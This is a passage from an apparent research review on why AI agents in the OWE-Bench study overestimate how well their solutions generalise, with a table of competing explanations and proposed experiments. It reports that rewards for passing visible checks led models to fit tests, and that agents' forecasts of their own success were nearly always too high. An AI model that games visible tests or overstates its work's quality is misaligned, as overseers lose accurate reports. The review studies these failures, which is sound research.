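Missing information would also produce a different pattern of errors from the one in *OWE-Bench*. The agents there expected less than a third of the average gap, and when they missed, they nearly always overestimated how well a solution would generalise. A forecaster who cannot tell whether the gap on a task will be 0 or 40 points should expect about 20, with a wide interval, and would be too high on some tasks and too low on others. The agents lacked a sense of how large such gaps usually are, which they could have learned from other tasks.

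However, the agents lacked the information that the benchmark's builders had rejected tasks on which leading agents did well, so they had less reason to expect a low score.

Human forecasts would help to show how much of the necessary information is missing from the task, but Cole and colleagues do not report any. In the closest comparison, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 judge picked the better of two published methods more often than a panel of experts did, which suggests that it used evidence the experts had missed. If so, poor performance by experts doesn't prove that a task lacks the necessary information.

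*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* cites a study by Cash and colleagues in which people and language models predicted their own success on simpler tasks, using trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures. The models' predictions were typically at least as accurate as people's. This suggests that people misjudge their own ability too, but answering trivia is very different from predicting how an aircraft design will fly in new conditions. A fairer comparison would give engineers the same task instructions and logs as the models in *OWE-Bench* and ask for the same forecasts.

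### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Most of the studies so far changed several things at once or measured only the solutions. A better experiment would keep the candidate solutions fixed and change one thing about the judge, the labels or the available information.

| Explanation | Evidence for | Evidence against | Experiment that would separate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rewards visible results | Rewards for passing visible checks produced test-fitting, and stricter rewards reduced it. Training on recorded outcomes improved ranking. | Many models stayed honest under the same rewards. The test-fitting studies did not measure judgement. | Train copies of one model with rewards from visible or hidden cases, then have both rank and forecast the same candidates. |
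| Models are too small or too old | GLM-5.2 ranked the same attempts much better than two small models. Claude models have become less overconfident. | Forecasts improve slowly and unevenly. Better solutions explain much of the fall in overconfidence. | Vary only size, or only reasoning effort, within one model family, and use candidates written by other models. |
| Measurement makes judges look worse | Many software tests are faulty. A bug-finding prompt reduced overconfidence. | Random noise cannot make nearly all forecasts too high. Overconfidence remained after better prompts. | Rescore the candidates on many new hidden cases, correct the labels by hand and see whether the same judgements look better. |
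| The task lacks the necessary information | Some hidden tests require details that the task never states. | Trained judges found useful evidence that experts missed. Missing information should not push most forecasts upwards. | Ask engineers and models for forecasts from the same materials, then describe the hidden cases and ask again. |
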